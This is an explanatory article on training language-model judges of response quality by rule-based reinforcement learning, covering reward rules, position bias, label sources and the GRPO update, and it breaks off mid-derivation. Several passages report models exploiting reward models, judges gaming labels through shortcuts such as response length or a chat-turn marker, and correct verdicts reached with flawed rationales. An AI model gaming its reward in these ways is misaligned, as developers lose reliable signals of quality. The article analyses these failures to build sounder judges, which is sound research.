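# Rule-based reinforcement learning for reward models, and whether it improves their reasoning about which response is better

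## Reward models, preference labels and judges that reason before they choose

A reward model estimates which of several responses to a prompt people would prefer. Developers of large language models use it in place of human evaluators because a chatbot generates too many responses during training for people to grade. Some reward models are themselves language models and write out their reasoning before they choose. Since early 2025, several research groups have trained such models by reinforcement learning with a simple rule that rewards a choice if it agrees with the recorded preference and otherwise gives no reward or a penalty. Scores on the standard tests have gone up, but they don't settle whether the models have also become better at finding what makes one response better than another, which is harder to measure.

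### Preference pairs and scalar scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response an annotator preferred. According to *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), developers usually show annotators a prompt with two responses and ask them to pick one. Some projects also ask how strong the preference is, or have annotators rank four or more responses at once. Annotators often disagree, and on several older datasets this limits the accuracy a reward model can reach to somewhere between 60 and 70%.

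Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained, called the policy, generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from its starting point. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several responses from a model that has finished training.

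The traditional design is the scalar reward model, a language model whose output layer gives a single number, $r(x, y)$, for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, in place of text. To get from numbers to preferences, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, in which the probability that people prefer one response rises with its lead in score over the other. Training minimises

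$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\phi$ are the model's parameters. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the dataset, and the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference in scores into the probability that $y_w$ is preferred. If the scores are equal, that probability is 50% and the loss is about 0.69. If $y_w$ scores two points higher, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

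A scalar score comes with no explanation. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave a scalar reward model three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which names quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer false but lowered its score only to 4.47, and a longer version of the false answer scored 4.66. A developer can see from these scores that the model has gone wrong, but not whether the error had no effect on the score or extra length outweighed it.

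### Judges, verdicts and rationales

A generative reward model, or judge, can still write text. It takes in the prompt and both responses, writes out its reasoning (the rationale), and then chooses a response (the verdict). *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives a short example in which the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A reads "Dolphin and shark." Response B reads "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." The trained judge writes that B has more detail but lists three species when the prompt asks for two, and it chooses A. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the base model without that training, writes that B's list is more comprehensive.

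Suppose the label favours A. The deciding factor is the number in the prompt. A rationale based only on A being short, or on A putting the dolphin first, would lead to the same verdict. A program that checks only the verdict cannot distinguish either rationale from one based on the number.

Some judges write a rationale and then score each response, often from 1 to 10, instead of naming a winner. The response with the higher score counts as the judge's choice.

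### From checkable mathematics to checkable preferences

Mahan and colleagues had already used preference labels to select rationales for training. Following an earlier method called the Self-Taught Reasoner, they had the judge generate rationales and trained it on those that ended in the labelled verdict. This left accuracy at 67.4% on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, no better than the 67.75% the base model reached when prompted to reason. A second version, which also trained the judge away from rationales that ended in wrong verdicts, reached 73.9%, level with a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data.

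*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a variant of RLHF that replaces the reward model with a checking program. A correct answer earns a fixed reward and a wrong one earns zero. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes a model trained this way on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. A program compared final answers with the known ones or ran code against test cases, and the model earned a further reward for correct formatting. The rewards did not depend on the content of the reasoning. During training, average accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while the written reasoning grew longer and began to include checks of earlier steps.

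DeepSeek didn't use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, because large-scale reinforcement learning tends to exploit their errors. For open-ended requests, it had no program that could check the answers, so it used scalar reward models. It limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to the same exploitation. A reward model that was harder to exploit would therefore be useful, and DeepSeek's own training method offered a possible way to build one.

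Rule-based reinforcement learning can be applied to judges by treating preference labels as the correct answers. A program cannot check whether a letter of condolence is good, but once an annotator has compared two letters and recorded a preference, a program can check whether the judge chose the same one. This check measures only agreement with the label. If the annotator was careless, or a second annotator would have chosen differently, the judge still receives its reward for matching the first annotator's choice.

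Five judges built on this idea appeared within months. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. They argued that judging calls for reasoning, since supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate given judgements) had helped least in the categories of question that needed the most reasoning, though their trend line runs through only five categories. In April, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented DeepSeek-GRM, a judge of 27 billion parameters, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, had some of their models imitate rationales from stronger models before applying reinforcement learning. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) started from models already trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and used no example rationales for judging. At Meta, Whitehouse, Wang and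 colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on pairs of responses that they labelled according to how they had produced each response. All five projects used the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each sampled rationale and verdict against others for the same input.

In this literature, "rule-based" describes the check that produces the reward. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) applies the term to correctness checks and format constraints, and contrasts these with rewards from a learned model. The term does not refer to written rules of conduct, such as the principles in Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model follows a list of stated values when it assesses responses. DeepSeek-GRM uses both written principles and a rule-based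 reward. The judge writes principles suited to each prompt, uses them to criticise the responses, and gives its scores. A fixed rule then compares the scores with the label and rewards the judge only if the scores put the responses in the right order, however good the principles are.

### Two meanings of better judging

A judge can improve by agreeing with the preference labels more often, or by giving rationales that identify the differences that matter to which response is better. People tend to use a reward model's "reasoning ability" to mean both, but a judge can agree with the labels more often without giving better rationales.

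*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, to show that judges can reach the same verdict for different reasons. In one example, the prompt asked for advertisements for something called Tips, within a limit of 100 characters. A human expert preferred response B and gave four reasons, including that response A left out the name and broke the limit. Both models chose B. The rationale from o3 included three of the expert's four reasons, while o3-mini's included none. It cited B's emoji and B's statement that its advertisements were under 100 characters, without counting any. Over the whole test set, the two models' verdicts were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationales matched the annotators' reasons almost 50% less well. The paper uses "deceptive alignment" for a correct verdict reached without the evidence that justifies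 it. The term is unfortunate, since in AI safety it usually means a model that feigns good behaviour during training, and "spurious correctness" would be plainer.

When a judge chooses between only two responses, it can often be right by luck. If it finds the decisive difference in a share $p$ of pairs and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is $a = p + (1-p)/2$, and the fraction of its correct verdicts that are lucky is $(1-a)/a$. At 80% accuracy, a quarter of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses; at 60%, two thirds are. If a model guesses in the same way on mathematics problems with a thousand possible answers, luck accounts for only about one in four thousand of its correct answers at 80% accuracy. A correct verdict is therefore much weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a correct answer in mathematics.

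A judge that relies on a shortcut can be more misleading than one that guesses at random. If annotators in a dataset mostly favoured the longer response, a judge that always picks the longer one will beat chance there without comparing the contents.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a second paper from Alibaba, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, also starts from the contrast with mathematics. It notes that people who train models on mathematics either discard multiple-choice questions or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer, because a model can pick the right option without sound reasoning. Neither remedy works for preference pairs, which are always two-way choices. When the researchers compared judges' critiques with human ones, they put the rate of correct verdicts with flawed critiques at 26.10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44.24% for a 7-billion-parameter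 version of RM-R1. These figures are probably rough, because they depend on a language model's opinion of whether two critiques are similar, and a critique that differs from the annotator's may still be good. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques, but a correct verdict is only weak evidence that the critique was sound.

Even with newer methods, a correct verdict does not guarantee a sound justification, an observation that *Judging the Justification* (October 2026) takes as its starting point.

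### The benchmarks

Five benchmarks supply most of the published figures. RewardBench, from March 2024, tests whether a reward model picks the better response in chat, safety and reasoning tasks, often where the difference is subtle but checkable, such as a bug or a false statement. RM-Bench pairs right and wrong responses in several styles to test whether a model detects small errors of content even when the wrong response is longer or better formatted. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 49 real-world scenarios and tests both choices between two responses and the selection of the best from a larger set. *JudgeBench* (2024) has difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, labelled by objective correctness rather than taste. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which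 combines human preferences with checkable answers to predict how good a policy will be after training with a given reward model.

A reward model can score well on one of these benchmarks and much worse on another. In the comparison Chen and colleagues published with *RM-R1*, the scalar model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 93.8% on RewardBench and 67.3% on RM-Bench. The score expected from guessing also varies. It is 50% for a single choice between two responses, but some researchers show the judge each pair twice, with the order swapped, and count a success only if both verdicts are right. Independent coin tosses would score 25% on this measure, called position-consistent accuracy. Whitehouse and colleagues use it to report JudgeBench results, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 32.3% before any training as a judge.

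All five benchmarks grade only the verdict, not the rationale. To grade the rationale, researchers need a record of why annotators chose as they did, which most preference datasets lack. HelpSteer3, a collection of expert comparisons with written reasons, is one of the few exceptions, and both Alibaba papers rely on it.

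## Turning a preference label into a reward

The training reward, like the benchmark scores, does not depend on the rationale. A program computes the reward in a few steps from the judge's text and a label the judge never sees.

### From a pair to a number

A program first inserts the prompt and the two responses into a fixed template of instructions, leaving out the label. In the template for J1, Whitehouse and colleagues ask the judge to write its criteria, a detailed comparison and, where it helps, a reference answer. They also tell it to ignore the order and length of the responses. The judge has to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its verdict, the letter A or B, between another. Chen and colleagues prescribe more in their main template for RM-R1, where the judge first classifies each prompt as "chat" or "reasoning". For a reasoning prompt, the judge solves the problem itself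 and then checks both responses against its solution. For a chat prompt, it draws up a weighted list of criteria, justifies them and applies them.

The judge then writes several rollouts for the same input, five in J1 and seven in RM-R1. It chooses its words partly at random, so the rollouts can differ in both reasoning and verdict. A parser, which is a short piece of code, looks for the answer tags in each rollout and extracts the letter between them. Finally, a rule compares that letter, $\hat{l}$, with the label, $l$. The rule for RM-R1 is

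$$R_{\text{RM-R1}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{l} = l \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the main rule for J1 is

$$R_{\text{J1}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{l} = l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a judge matches the label with probability $p$, its average reward is $2p - 1$ under the first rule and $p$ under the second. Both averages rise with $p$, so both rules reward the same behaviour. A rollout whose reasoning supports response B throughout but whose final answer is A still earns the full reward if the label is A.

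The parser can't find a verdict in some rollouts. The judge may call a tie, leave out the tags, or hit the length limit (4,096 tokens, or pieces of words, in J1 and 8,192 in RM-R1). All these cases fall under "otherwise" in the reward rules, so they earn the same reward as a wrong verdict, which is −1 in RM-R1 and 0 in J1.

### Rewards for format

Developers can also reward the format separately, so that the judge learns to produce readable answers even while its verdicts are still poor. Chen and colleagues did this in comparison runs of *RM-R1* that started without example rationales. They gave 1 point for the correct format and another for the correct verdict, so a correctly formatted rollout with the wrong verdict still earned half the maximum. They also tried a format reward on their main models but left it out because it made no significant difference. They attribute this to the models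 having already learned the format by imitating rationales from stronger models.

A format reward also made little difference to J1-Llama-8B, which Whitehouse and colleagues trained directly from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Accuracy went from 59.2% to 58.3% on PPE Correctness, the part of PPE with checkable answers, and from 85.7% to 85.6% on RewardBench. Adding a negative reward for wrong verdicts instead gave 59.1% and 85.4%. With the negative reward, position-consistent accuracy rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench and fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on FollowBenchEval, which tests instructions with several constraints. These sets contain only 350 and 205 pairs, so the changes amount to about ten and thirteen pairs. The drop on RM-Bench, from 73.4% to 70.8%, is harder to attribute to chance because that test has about 4,000 samples. Overall, though, the choice between 0 and −1 for a wrong verdict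 matters little, partly because GRPO measures each reward against the average of its group.

*Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) got a very different result. Its rule gives 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and subtracts 0.5 for a wrong format. Without the format penalty, RewardBench accuracy fell from 90.5% to 79.4% for a judge built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and from 85.3% to 81.6% for one built on the 7-billion-parameter version. These judges had also imitated example rationales before reinforcement learning, but only 707 of them, compared with about 8,700 for RM-R1. That might explain why they had not reliably learned the format. However, J1 used no examples and did fine without a format reward, so the number of examples can't be the whole explanation.

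### Rewards for scores

A judge that scores the responses needs a slightly different rule. In one variant of J1, the judge gives each response a score from 0 to 10, and the program checks whether the preferred response has the higher score. This variant reached 59.7% on PPE Correctness, against 59.2% for the version that names a winner. Whitehouse and colleagues also had a judge write both scores and a verdict and rewarded only the verdict, which gave 59.3%. Scores have the practical advantage that a developer can use them to rank more than two responses or to see how strongly the judge prefers one.

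JudgeLRM's rule uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Its training data come with a score from 1 to 10 for each response, and Chen and colleagues add up four terms:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{relation}} + r_{\text{absolute}} + r_{\text{confidence}}$$

- The format term is 1 if all the tags are in order, −0.5 if a score lies outside the scale, and −1 for severe errors.
- The relation term is 2 if the judge's scores put the responses in the same order as the labelled scores, and −1.5 otherwise. If the labelled scores are equal, the judge has to give a tie.
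- The absolute term is 1 if both scores match exactly. It is 0.6 if the order is right and the two errors add up to at most 2 points.
- The confidence term is 0.2 if the order is right and the gap between the judge's scores is at least as wide as the labelled gap.

Suppose the labelled scores are 8 and 5. A judge with correctly formatted output would then earn the following rewards:

| Judge's scores | Format | Relation | Absolute | Confidence | Total |
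|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 9 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 7 and 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 3 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 5 and 8 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Most of the reward depends on the order of the scores, but the smaller terms seem to help. On PandaLM, a test of about 1,000 comparisons labeled by people, the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLRM matched their labels 78.28% of the time, compared with 75.78% without the absolute and confidence terms. Chen and colleagues also tried a bonus of 0.2 for reasoning longer than 120 tokens, which a program can easily check, but it did not improve the judge. Agreement stayed at 78.28%, while the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 75.05 to 71.34.

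If the reward depends on the size of the judge's scores, the judge can exploit it in a new way. Huang and colleagues found that their judge tended to give extreme scores, so they had it rate only the strength of its preference, from 1 to 3. They then added a reward term based on the distance between this rating and the labelled strength. Their printed formula adds the distance to the reward, although it presumably serves as a penalty. With a weight of 0.2, the term raised the 32-billion-parameter judge's RewardBench accuracy from 89.5% to 90.5%, but with a weight of 0.5, accuracy fell to 74.8%. The 7-billion-parameter judge did best without the term.

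DeepSeek-GRM can score any number of responses at once. Let $S_i$ be the judge's score for response $i$ out of $n$, and let $j$ be the response that the labels rank highest. The rule is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n \geq 2 \text{ and } S_j > S_i \text{ for every } i \neq j \\ 1 & \text{if } n = 1 \text{ and } S_1 \text{ equals the labelled score} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The best response must rank strictly first, so a tie for first place earns −1. The order of the other responses doesn't affect the reward. A judge that picks at random from four responses earns the positive reward a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for pairs.

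Some developers also adjust the reward according to the judge's confidence. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge of stories with the same +1 and −1 as RM-R1, but multiplied each reward by a weight that depends on entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Low entropy counts as confidence. The reward for a mistake is −1.5 if the judge was confident and −1 if it was unsure. The reward for a correct verdict is +1.5 if the judge was unsure but only +0.5 if it was confident, because the judge has presumably mastered such pairs already.

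### Position bias

Many judges favour the first response or the second regardless of content. Researchers measure this position bias by showing a judge the same pair in both orders and counting how often its verdict flips. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each, without allowing ties. GPT-OSS-120b flipped on 24% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1 on up to 53%. A judge choosing at random would flip on 50%. According to the survey by Pan and colleagues, the bias is strongest when the responses are close in quality. Those are also the pairs for which a developer most needs a careful judge.

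Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily remove position bias. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model scored 75.8% on PPE's pairs about following checkable instructions with the responses in one order, and 29.6% with the order reversed. The average is 52.7%, barely better than chance, but a developer who tested only the favourable order would have thought the model was a good judge.

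The basic rule does little to discourage a judge from relying on position. If the better response comes first in half the training pairs, a judge that always picks the first response is right half the time and earns as much reward as one that guesses. If the better response comes first more often, always picking the first response earns more than guessing. Whitehouse and colleagues removed this advantage in J1 by including every pair in both orders, so that a judge that always picks the same position is right exactly once per pair.

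They also tested a stricter rule, the consistency reward, which gives 1 only if the judge picks the preferred response in both orders, so a judge that always picks the first response earns nothing. Both orders must be in the same training batch. The table shows results on PPE Correctness, in per cent, for these judges and for a pointwise judge, which scores each response separately. All the judges are based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

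| Judge | Right in order 1 | Right in order 2 | Right in both | Flips or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, untrained | 54.7 | 54.1 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| Pairwise, each pair in one random order | 58.3 | 57.6 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Pairwise, each pair in both orders | 59.2 | 58.4 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| Pairwise, with consistency reward | 58.4 | 58.2 | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| Pointwise, untrained | – | – | 42.9 | 25.1 |
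| Pointwise, trained | – | – | 53.8 | 9.4 |

Training on both orders made almost no difference on PPE Correctness, but it raised position-consistent accuracy on JudgeBench from 36.6% to 42.0%. Adding the consistency reward raised this accuracy from 42.0% to 45.4% on JudgeBench and from 39.1% to 43.9% on PPE Correctness, where it also cut flipped verdicts from 36.8% to 28.7%.

However, the consistency reward slightly lowered the judge's accuracy in both orders. Based on the figures in the table, the share of pairs it got wrong in both orders rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Verdicts became more stable, but about as many became consistently wrong as consistently right. *FiRE* (2026), a study of judges for machine translation, makes a similar point: an evaluator can give the same verdict in both orders and still agree poorly with people. A developer who wants stable rewards for a policy may still value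 the added consistency, but it is not evidence that the judge is better at telling good responses from bad ones.

Other groups have also built consistency into training. *ConsistRM* (2026) reports that ordinary training improved a consistency score by only 1.4 points, compared with 5.3 for a method that accounts for the judge's consistency. *J4R* (2025) changes GRPO so that it treats the two response orders as equivalent starting points and compares rollouts from both. If a judge always picks the first response, its rollouts for one order all earn the same reward, so it learns nothing from comparing them. When the algorithm pools the two orders, half the rollouts earn more than the other half. Model size helps too. J1-Llama-70B flipped its verdict on 21.9% of the PPE Correctness pairs without any consistency reward.

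### Scoring each response alone

A pointwise judge sees only one response at a time, so it can't favour a response because of its position. But a preference label doesn't show what score either response deserves. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore split each pair into two inputs. The judge writes a rationale and a score from 0 to 10 for each response without seeing the other. The program then compares the two scores and gives a reward of 1 if the preferred response has the higher one. If the judge assesses the better response well but overrates the worse one enough to match or exceed its score, it gets no reward for either, and the missing reward doesn't show which rationale was at fault.

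The trained pointwise judge has the best result in the table, with 53.8% of pairs right and 9.4% tied. Much of its lead comes from the format. The untrained model already gets 42.9% right when it scores responses separately, nearly as many as the pairwise judge gets right in both orders after training with the consistency reward. The scoring also puts the pairwise judge at a disadvantage, because every flip counts as a failure even though one of the two verdicts was right. With its ties broken at random, the pointwise judge would be right on 58.5% of pairs, while the pairwise judge trained with the consistency reward averages 58.3% over the two orders. The two judges are about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and differ mainly in whether they tie or flip when uncertain.

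Scoring responses separately can work much worse than comparing them directly when the labels are human preferences, where differences are often slight. The 70-billion-parameter pointwise judge matched only 50.6% of the labels in PPE Preference, while its pairwise counterpart matched 66.3%. The pointwise judge reached 65.1% when Whitehouse and colleagues averaged 32 scores for each response, which breaks most ties but requires far more computation per comparison.

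### Where the labels come from

What a judge can learn from the reward depends on what the label actually records.

Human annotators supplied the labels in HelpSteer2, one of the datasets used for both RM-R1 and Think-J. Li and colleagues hired professional screenwriters to compare more than 4,000 pairs of stories. Both sets of labels record preferences, and the screenwriters' preferences were informed ones. Li and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the same pairs in both orders. It agreed with the screenwriters both times on about 1,400 pairs, and they trained their judge to imitate Gemini's rationales for those. They used the other pairs for reinforcement learning. These include the pairs on which a strong model and a professional disagreed, so they are probably the most useful for training, but they may also contain a higher proportion of doubtful labels.

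Preference labels can also come from public votes, which are cheaper to collect. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one. PPE Preference consists of about 10,200 such comparisons, with prompts in more than 121 languages. Visitors vote for the answer they like, and may not check whether it is true. Huang and colleagues describe these data as relatively noisy. When they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on rationales for 1,000 random pairs from Chatbot Arena, its RewardBench accuracy fell from 68.8% to 68.3%. With 1,000 pairs from Skywork, a filtered collection, it rose to 75.4%. The model was trained by imitation, so these results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. RewardBench also favours checkable differences between answers, so its scores may understate what a judge learns from votes.

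A stronger model can label far more pairs than people can. JudgeLRM's 100,000 training examples carry scores from GPT-4, so Chen and colleagues in effect rewarded their judge for agreeing with GPT-4, even when GPT-4 was wrong. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's agreement with human labels on PandaLM from 63.96% to 78.28%, so GPT-4's scores evidently match people's preferences much of the time. To get more reliable labels, Li and colleagues added story pairs on which several models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all reached the same verdict whichever story came first. This filter removes pairs whose labels depend on position, but it can't remove a preference that all the models share, and it probably discards many of the closest comparisons. *ConsistRM* partly replaces outside labels with ones the judge helps generate.

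Developers can also build pairs so that they know in advance which response is worse. Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 entirely on such pairs, so they needed no human comparisons. About 17,000 of the pairs use prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. To make the worse response, a language model rewrites the user's instruction into a "noisy" variant and answers that instead. If the user asked for a packing list for Norway in winter, for instance, the variant might ask about summer. Another 5,000 pairs use competition problems from the MATH dataset, and the worse response in each has a wrong final answer. RM-R1's training data include 8,000 pairs of programs made similarly, by having a model insert bugs into code.

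Some of these labels are more reliable than others. In the MATH pairs, the label reflects whether the final answer is correct, but not how clear or well argued the solution is. An inserted bug is nearly as good a reason to prefer the program without it. In the WildChat pairs, the label shows only that one response answers a question the user didn't ask. That response will usually be worse, but nobody has compared the two, and a judge can often pick the right one by checking relevance alone.

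J1's gains from these labels depended on the model's size. Training raised the 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on PPE Correctness from 65.7% to 72.9%, but on PPE Preference only from 65.9% to 66.3%. That difference would make sense if the judge mostly learned to spot errors from the labels. But the 8-billion-parameter judge gained about 4 points on both benchmarks, so constructed pairs can also improve agreement with human preferences, at least in a weaker model.

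Automatic methods of making pairs can leave traces that reveal the preferred response. In the Skywork collection, Chen and colleagues found a group of pairs in which a marker that opens a new chat turn appeared in every rejected response and no accepted one. The rejected responses also tended to have several turns, while the accepted ones had only one. These pairs made up about 30% of the collection and were mostly about mathematics and code. A judge could have earned the full reward on them by looking for the marker, without checking any calculations, so Chen and colleagues removed all of these pairs before training RM-R1.

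## How the training update works and what it can teach

After the program assigns rewards, GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the average for its pair. It then updates the judge's parameters to make above-average rollouts more likely and below-average ones less likely. The label can influence the rationale only through this comparison, which limits what the label can teach.

### One update, step by step

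Suppose the judge writes $G$ rollouts for one pair and they earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. GRPO gives each rollout an advantage,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If six out of eight rollouts are correct and the rule gives 1 or 0, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of 0.25/0.433, or +0.58, and each wrong one has −0.75/0.433, or −1.73. A wrong rollout counts three times as much as a correct one here because there are a third as many.

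The algorithm then gives each token $t$ of rollout $i$ a value, $m_{i,t}$, and averages these values over the rollout:

$$m_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ c_{i,t}\hat{A}_i\big), \qquad L_i = \frac{m_{i,1} + \dots + m_{i,|o_i|}}{|o_i|}$$

It adjusts the judge's parameters $\theta$ to increase the average over all the rollouts, minus a penalty:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_1 + \dots + L_G}{G}\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

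Here $o_i$ is the text of rollout $i$, $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens, and $c_{i,t}$ is the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ kept within the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. The ratio is the current probability of token $t$ divided by its probability when the judge wrote it. The two probabilities can differ because trainers usually make several updates with the same rollouts. For RM-R1, Chen and colleagues split batches of 1,024 into smaller ones of 128, so the judge had already changed before it was trained on the later ones. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.2, which means the objective stops increasing once a token's probability has risen by 20% in a correct rollout or fallen by 20% in a wrong one.

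The last term, the KL penalty, measures how far the judge's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the judge from before reinforcement learning. RM-R1 used a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.001. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used 0.00003 for its judges of creative writing, which leaves the judge much freer to change. The penalty depends on how closely the rationale's wording resembles what the earlier model would have written, not on whether the rationale is true.

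Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, from the first line of the rationale to the letter of the verdict. If a rollout misquotes response B but reaches the correct verdict, the update makes the misquotation more likely along with everything else. Over many pairs, training should discourage misquotations that tend to lead to wrong verdicts, but nothing in the reward discourages those that have no effect on the verdict.

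Dividing by $|o_i|$ weakens the per-token penalty on long wrong answers. If two wrong rollouts both have an advantage of −1.73 and one is five times as long, each token in the longer one gets only a fifth of the penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops both this division and the one by the standard deviation. When used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, Dr. GRPO kept response length under control and made wrong answers much shorter. Longer rationales are therefore weak evidence of deeper reasoning. Chen and colleagues took the steady lengthening in the RM-R1 runs without example rationales as a sign that the model was learning to reason, but their published objective includes the division by length.

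### Which pairs produce a signal

If all eight rollouts are correct, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the pair teaches the judge nothing. The same happens if all eight are wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out how much each group contributes in between. With $k$ correct rollouts out of $G$ and only two possible rewards, the update from one pair, before clipping and the KL penalty come into play, is

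$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-\big)$$

Here $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction in which to move the parameters to make the correct rollouts more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same for the wrong ones. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the rewards under the 1/0 rule. For eight rollouts it gives the following:

| Correct rollouts | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one | Factor |
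|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

If the judge matches the label with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ rollouts in a group agree is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a pair the judge gets right 90% of the time, this chance is 43% with eight rollouts and 59% with the five used for J1. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to about 216,000 mathematics problems that Llama 3.1 8B had attempted 64 times each. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would have produced no update.

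Trainers save computation by removing such pairs in advance. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) first trained their judge to imitate example rationales. They then had it judge each remaining pair eight times, kept the pairs it got right between two and six times, and used 5,000 of these for reinforcement learning. The lower limit probably also removes some wrong labels, since a competent judge will nearly always disagree with them.

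A selection made before training goes out of date as the judge improves. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, the share of unanimous groups kept rising as the model mastered more problems. The DAPO algorithm deals with this by discarding unanimous groups during training and sampling replacements. It learned fastest in the simulation but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

Selecting pairs by success rate works less well for judges than for models that solve mathematics problems, because a judge can often be right by guessing. The factor in the table is largest when half the verdicts are right. A judge that guesses at random will be right two to six times out of eight on 93% of pairs, so the filter keeps nearly all of these pairs, along with those the judge partly understands. When the judge is guessing, the reasoning in its correct rollouts doesn't differ systematically from the reasoning in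 its wrong ones, so the update changes the rationales more or less at random. The update also makes the labelled verdict more likely for that pair, and the judge may simply memorise the verdict.

When every rollout in a group reaches the same verdict, the update also can't favor the ones with better reasoning. If one of eight correct rollouts finds a factual error and another merely counts words, both have an advantage of zero. Chen, Huang and colleagues give this as a reason to reward more than the verdict.

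### Different rewards, same update

RM-R1 gives −1 for a wrong verdict and J1 gives 0, but GRPO turns both into the same advantages. Suppose every reward $r$ becomes $ar + b$, with $a$ positive. The average becomes $a\bar{r} + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$, so

$$\frac{(ar_i + b) - (a\bar{r} + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

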